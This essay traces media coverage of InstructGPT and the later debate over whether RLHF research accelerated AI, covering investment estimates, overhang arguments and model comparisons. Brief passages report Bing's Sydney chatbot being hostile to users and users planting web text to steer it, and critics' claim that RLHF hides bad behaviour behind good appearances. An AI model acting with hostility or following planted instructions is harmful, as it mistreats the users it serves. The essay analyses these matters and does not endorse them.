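The headline of Tech Brew's *Meet InstructGPT, OpenAI's answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation* (2022) is typical of the coverage. Tech Brew noted that GPT-3 had produced violent language more than 60% of the time when researchers asked it to complete a sentence containing the word "Muslims". It reported that the new models followed instructions better, were less likely to produce misinformation and were at least slightly less toxic. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions*, a news item for software developers, contains nearly the same sentence. Axios added that the models were no less biased than GPT-3. Neither Axios nor InfoQ mentioned that toxicity fell only when the prompt told the model to be respectful.

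Some coverage mixed up the models and their scores. In *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, DeepLearning.AI swapped the scores for truthfulness and toxicity, so a higher toxicity score appeared better. The toxicity figures came from 175B models, but the next sentence gave InstructGPT's size as 1.3 billion parameters, so a reader would credit the small model with the larger models' scores.

Other journalists thought the 1.3B model was the one OpenAI was selling. Kahn wrote in Fortune that customers could still choose "the larger GPT-3". PC Gamer's *Human reinforced learning could mean 'more truthful and less toxic' AI* gave InstructGPT's size as 1.3 billion parameters and said it "has simply been better trained". In fact, OpenAI's flagship instruction-following model was in the same size class as GPT-3. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI's announcement gave the size of the small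 model in the paper but not the sizes of the models on sale.

Kahn also gave an early version of the product interpretation, writing that most businesses care about safety and trustworthiness once a model reaches a certain level of performance, and that academic benchmarks may be a poor guide to what they want. That condition matters because OpenAI had not shown that a 1.3B model reaches that level for work such as answering questions from a manual.

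Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told VentureBeat that the performance was impressive and that RLHF would probably become a standard method for many tasks. VentureBeat itself was less sure, writing that people from different backgrounds judge toxicity differently and that OpenAI had not investigated how its labelers might have introduced bias. This was a little unfair because OpenAI had surveyed its labelers and repeated the comparison with a second group, though neither step measured bias in how labelers judged toxicity.

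### From "preferred" to "equal performance"

In *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher with a page on an MIT Media Lab website called the paper fantastic work and predicted it would be a big deal. The researcher thought people interested only in capabilities should pay attention too, "given the equal performance with ~100x fewer parameters".

OpenAI reported which model's outputs labelers preferred. Describing the result as "equal performance" treats that preference as a measure of ability, which assumes that labelers prefer the outputs of the more capable model. That assumption is reasonable when both models answer the question, but GPT-3 often continued the prompt instead.

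Suppose GPT-3 could solve 60% of some kind of task but attempted it only half the time, while a small tuned model could solve 40% and always attempted it. GPT-3 would succeed 30% of the time and the small model 40%, so labelers would tend to prefer the less capable model. A better prompt would raise GPT-3's success rate without changing its ability. "Equal performance" can therefore describe what a user got from a plain request, but the benchmark scores show that the 1.3B model had not become as capable as GPT-3.

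InfoQ blurred human preference and capability within a few sentences. It acknowledged that GPT-3 often did better on benchmarks, said that human preference was a better predictor of real-world performance, and then warned that InstructGPT could do more damage in malicious hands because it was "more powerful". The worry about misuse was reasonable, but OpenAI's tests suggest that the risk came from greater obedience rather than greater power, since InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to.

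One early user of the full-sized instruction-following model, who already knew GPT-3's davinci and curie models well, was amazed by it after about 12 hours of use. The user also warned that it sometimes gave very plausible fake answers.

*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* also suggested separating the effect of the training algorithm from that of the human preference data. A year later, much of the dispute about InstructGPT's influence depended on that distinction.

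### The argument that alignment work did harm

Many alignment researchers believe that AI systems more capable than people could be catastrophic and that time to learn how to control them is limited. They see a drawback in techniques that make AI more useful, because useful products attract money, which speeds up progress. By this reasoning, InstructGPT's success may have done harm if the method mainly produced a better product or an inexpensive gain in capability.

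Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work two years after leaving OpenAI. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built basic solutions, and that more ambitious proposals need the same components as RLHF. But he did not think progress on RLHF was automatically progress on alignment. He thought each project needed its own argument that it would help fix an important failure.

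Christiano did not think RLHF mattered much to AI companies' revenue yet. He wrote that imitation learning (fine-tuning a model on good examples) worked nearly as well, and that cruder methods could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to become more valuable with time, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He also thought safety researchers were too few, and too little focused on speed, to be responsible for much of the field's progress.

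Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would only store up faster progress for later. People would underestimate AI for longer and invest less, then invest much more quickly once they realised their mistake. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. He thought it would be much safer if training a transformative AI system cost $10 billion than if it cost $1 billion, because spending that is already high has less room to rise suddenly.

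He also thought it was unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

Some critics also objected that RLHF covers up problems by training models to avoid only the behaviour that looks bad. Christiano agreed that some bad behaviour looks fine. He answered that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, and that without it companies would hide the same problems with cruder methods.

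### Habryka's $10 billion estimate

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by the claim about revenue so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models.

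The first claim was too strong. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 model, and Christiano pointed out that capabilities had improved significantly between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He said ChatGPT also succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk to the public instead of serving developers and had made it much easier to try, and because people had not noticed how good language models already were.

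Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable too. If ChatGPT deserved that much credit, so did Google's decisions, Microsoft's money, earlier GPT models and many other things, and the total would far exceed the variation in investment to be explained.

Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google. He thought the total could easily vary by 50% from year to year, and that successful products explained about half of this variation. That would put the effect of successful products at between $50 billion (200 × 0.5 × 0.5) and $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which Habryka thought was plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

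Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting so much as AI investment. Ten billion dollars is 5% of $200 billion and 2% of $500 billion, and he said he was probably happy to agree with an increase of that size. He also corrected his earlier objection in Habryka's favour, because it is the variances of independent causes that add up, not the sizes of their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes with effects of $10 billion each would account for all of the variation, because 100 × 10² = 100².

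Another participant thought Habryka's total was far too high and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. If four companies each invested $50 billion and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would need to hire about 55,000 people. An extra $10 billion would be a much larger share of a $50 billion total than of Habryka's. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion partly as a plausible share of a large total, so a smaller total would probably reduce that figure too.

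### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He did not show a calculation, but a simple model gives similar numbers. Suppose that investment grows by a fraction *g* each year and that ChatGPT raised it by a fraction *x*. The increase puts investment ahead of schedule by

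$$\text{time gained (in years)} = \frac{\ln(1 + x)}{\ln(1 + g)}$$

If investment doubles every year (*g* = 1), a 2% increase gains about 1.5 weeks and a 5% increase gains 3.7 weeks. If it triples every year, the gains are 0.9 and 2.3 weeks. The model assumes that progress depends only on money, but it also depends on people and time, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Christiano estimated that the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT was somewhat larger, at one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks, because he expected the money ChatGPT attracted to go more directly towards general AI than most AI investment, and so to count for three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He was more worried about new companies entering that race than about the 8–16 weeks, because he considered Google and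 Microsoft less careful than the leading AI laboratories.

These estimates are for ChatGPT, and only part of the effect is due to RLHF. Habryka put that part at half or more, which on his original figure is at least $5 billion, or 1–2.5% of investment. This is about half a week to a week by Christiano's conversion, and at least 4–8 weeks by Habryka's. They disagreed much more about why ChatGPT succeeded and how damaging the extra money was than about how much money there was.

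Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% when the bank UBS estimated the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of launch. UBS's analysts could not recall a consumer internet app in the previous 20 years that had grown faster.

Christiano also estimated the effect of his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which included early language model training as well as RLHF, in a footnote he added long after publishing the post. His "wild" guess was that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

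### The evidence from text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Christiano based his claim that imitation works nearly as well as reinforcement learning on two of OpenAI's API models. OpenAI had tuned text-davinci-002 by supervised learning and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. Direct comparisons he had seen suggested real but modest differences between them. These two models make a more informative comparison than GPT-3 and ChatGPT because they both belonged to the GPT-3.5 series.

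Other participants objected that OpenAI might have changed the training data or made other improvements to the later model, and that average scores on ordinary tasks may miss what matters most to a company. One commenter suspected that supervised fine-tuning was almost as good as RLHF at producing good answers but much worse at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how often it does something embarrassing. Another argued that small differences in accuracy were a poor guide to how the models would fare with hostile users.

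What the comparison shows also depends on the meaning of "RLHF". Some participants meant only reinforcement learning against a reward model, and others meant any training on human ratings, which would include text-davinci-002's training. Under the narrow definition, Christiano's evidence is fairly good, because a method without reinforcement learning did almost as well. Under the broad one, both models had RLHF, so the comparison can't show how much it mattered. Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 can't show this either, because it measures the combined effect of all the extra training.

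### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023, Habryka found what he considered better evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which had been hostile to users. Relying on another LessWrong user's guesses, he believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney for a few months with the best available alternative to RLHF. He concluded that RLHF made the difference between an economically viable product and an unviable one, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would not fix Sydney.

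A commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, although neither had gone through RLHF. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users planted text online to steer it, which people could not do with ChatGPT. Sydney is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, because the claim about its training was a guess and its behaviour had several other possible causes. But it did show that a company could release a capable chatbot that behaved badly enough to embarrass the company, the kind of failure Habryka thought RLHF prevented.

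### The chat interface

Several participants thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was free and easy to use. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion argued that model quality could not explain its popularity, because an instruction-following GPT-3.5 model was already available through the API and had not become as popular.

That model was text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-003 came out only a few days before ChatGPT, so nobody had time to see whether a model with reinforcement learning would have become popular without a chat interface. One user who had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. Another suspected that the improvement came from a longer memory for the conversation.

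ChatGPT's interface and training method also had a common origin. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, wrote that ChatGPT's direct predecessor was WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let GPT models browse the internet. WebGPT already had a question-and-answer format and was trained with human feedback. A researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, had justified it partly as alignment research, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. So even if the chat format explains most of ChatGPT's success, the people who built it were partly doing alignment work.

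### Whether others would have done it anyway

The commenter who credited the interface also thought that a company with a strong base model would obviously train it to follow instructions, and that several groups were already doing so when InstructGPT came out. They thought reinforcement learning improved on simpler methods, but not by enough to make a great difference to the industry. They were also not very optimistic about the alignment value of RLHF after the first few papers, and would regard a new paper that made RLHF twice as data-efficient as basically capabilities research.

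Other groups created the FLAN and T0 data collections, which supports the claim that instruction tuning was an obvious step. But the GPT-3 models trained on those collections did poorly with OpenAI's labelers, so a competitor needed the right kind of data as well as the idea, though not necessarily reinforcement learning.

Habryka thought it significant that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. The gap was in fact nearly two and a half years, counting from GPT-3's commercial launch. Christiano answered that Schulman's team would have built something equally good without the earlier alignment work. Habryka did not accept this as independent evidence, because Schulman was partly motivated by safety.

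DeepMind had used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow. But according to Ngo, Irving led that project after leaving OpenAI's safety team, so the example supports Habryka's point as much as it weakens it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had expected RLHF to fail and later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." But he was comparing RLHF with untuned models, not with supervised fine-tuning on good conversations.

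One critic pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the alignment researchers who developed it did no good either. Christiano replied that almost all research works by making things happen sooner, and that doing them earlier and in a different way still matters. This is a sensible answer, but it means the research's benefit also comes from a head start, which has to be weighed against the days or weeks by which the research sped up AI.

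The argument against this head start that Christiano found most convincing was that his team could have waited, because most of the research meant to follow RLHF hadn't worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only on later models. He had expected methods such as having AI systems debate each other to give interesting results with models the size of curie, and was wrong by about a factor of 100. He thought the bigger argument against the safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models in the first place.

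### Later retrospectives

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen called Christiano's essay "extremely thoughtful" but described practical alignment work as "extremely accelerationist". He argued that AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. Well-behaved models are more attractive to customers, investors and governments. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever had made nearly the same observation about the market in 2022, but as a point in favour of the work.

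Nielsen (2025) raised a different objection in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities without protecting the world from the technologies that AI could help people invent. The methods used to make models safe also make it cheaper to build unsafe ones. One research group spent only a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an openly available model to make it far more helpful with pandemic agents. InstructGPT showed that a little extra training can make a model do what its users want, and a little more can make it do what a dangerous user wants.

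Ngo changed his mind and now sides with Habryka. In a retrospective published by late August 2026, he writes that there is very little to distinguish the RLHF papers that led to InstructGPT from the work of a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capabilities. He had worked at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021, a move he now attributes largely to money, prestige and closeness to power. While writing the essay, he discovered that he had once voted down another researcher's post criticising AI companies, probably because he was afraid that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

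Ngo is particularly critical of the overhang argument. In the simplest model of progress, doing things earlier lets people do more later, because things take time. Speeding up now can slow later progress only if something else runs short, such as computer chips. But safety researchers had found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, which left fewer and fewer things that could run short. Investment did not run short either. According to figures he cites, AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

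This is a serious problem for Christiano's argument as a general policy, but it does not show that the argument was wrong about RLHF in particular, because no one can observe how investment would have grown without ChatGPT. Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He is more confident that people whose work tends to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

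Ngo also cited the 1.3B result to argue against Christiano, but he misread it. He quoted OpenAI's statement that labelers preferred the 1.3B model to a 175B GPT-3, and added in brackets that OpenAI had trained this GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning. That GPT-3 was the untuned model, and OpenAI did not claim that the 1.3B model beat the supervised one.

If Ngo's version were right, reinforcement learning would have made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size, even against a model that had already learned to follow instructions, and Christiano's claim about imitation would be very hard to defend. The correct figure for Ngo's purpose is the 175B InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the supervised model of the same size. This still supports him, though much less strongly, and it applies to a supervised model fine-tuned only on human-written answers.

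The researcher Beth Barnes suggested to Ngo that InstructGPT had probably overfitted to its labelers. Ngo thought this made little difference to his point, and OpenAI's experiment with held-out labelers somewhat supports his view.

Other participants have said less about their own part. According to Ngo, the closest Irving has come to a retrospective is his explanation of why he joined the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Irving wrote that technical safety work at AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".
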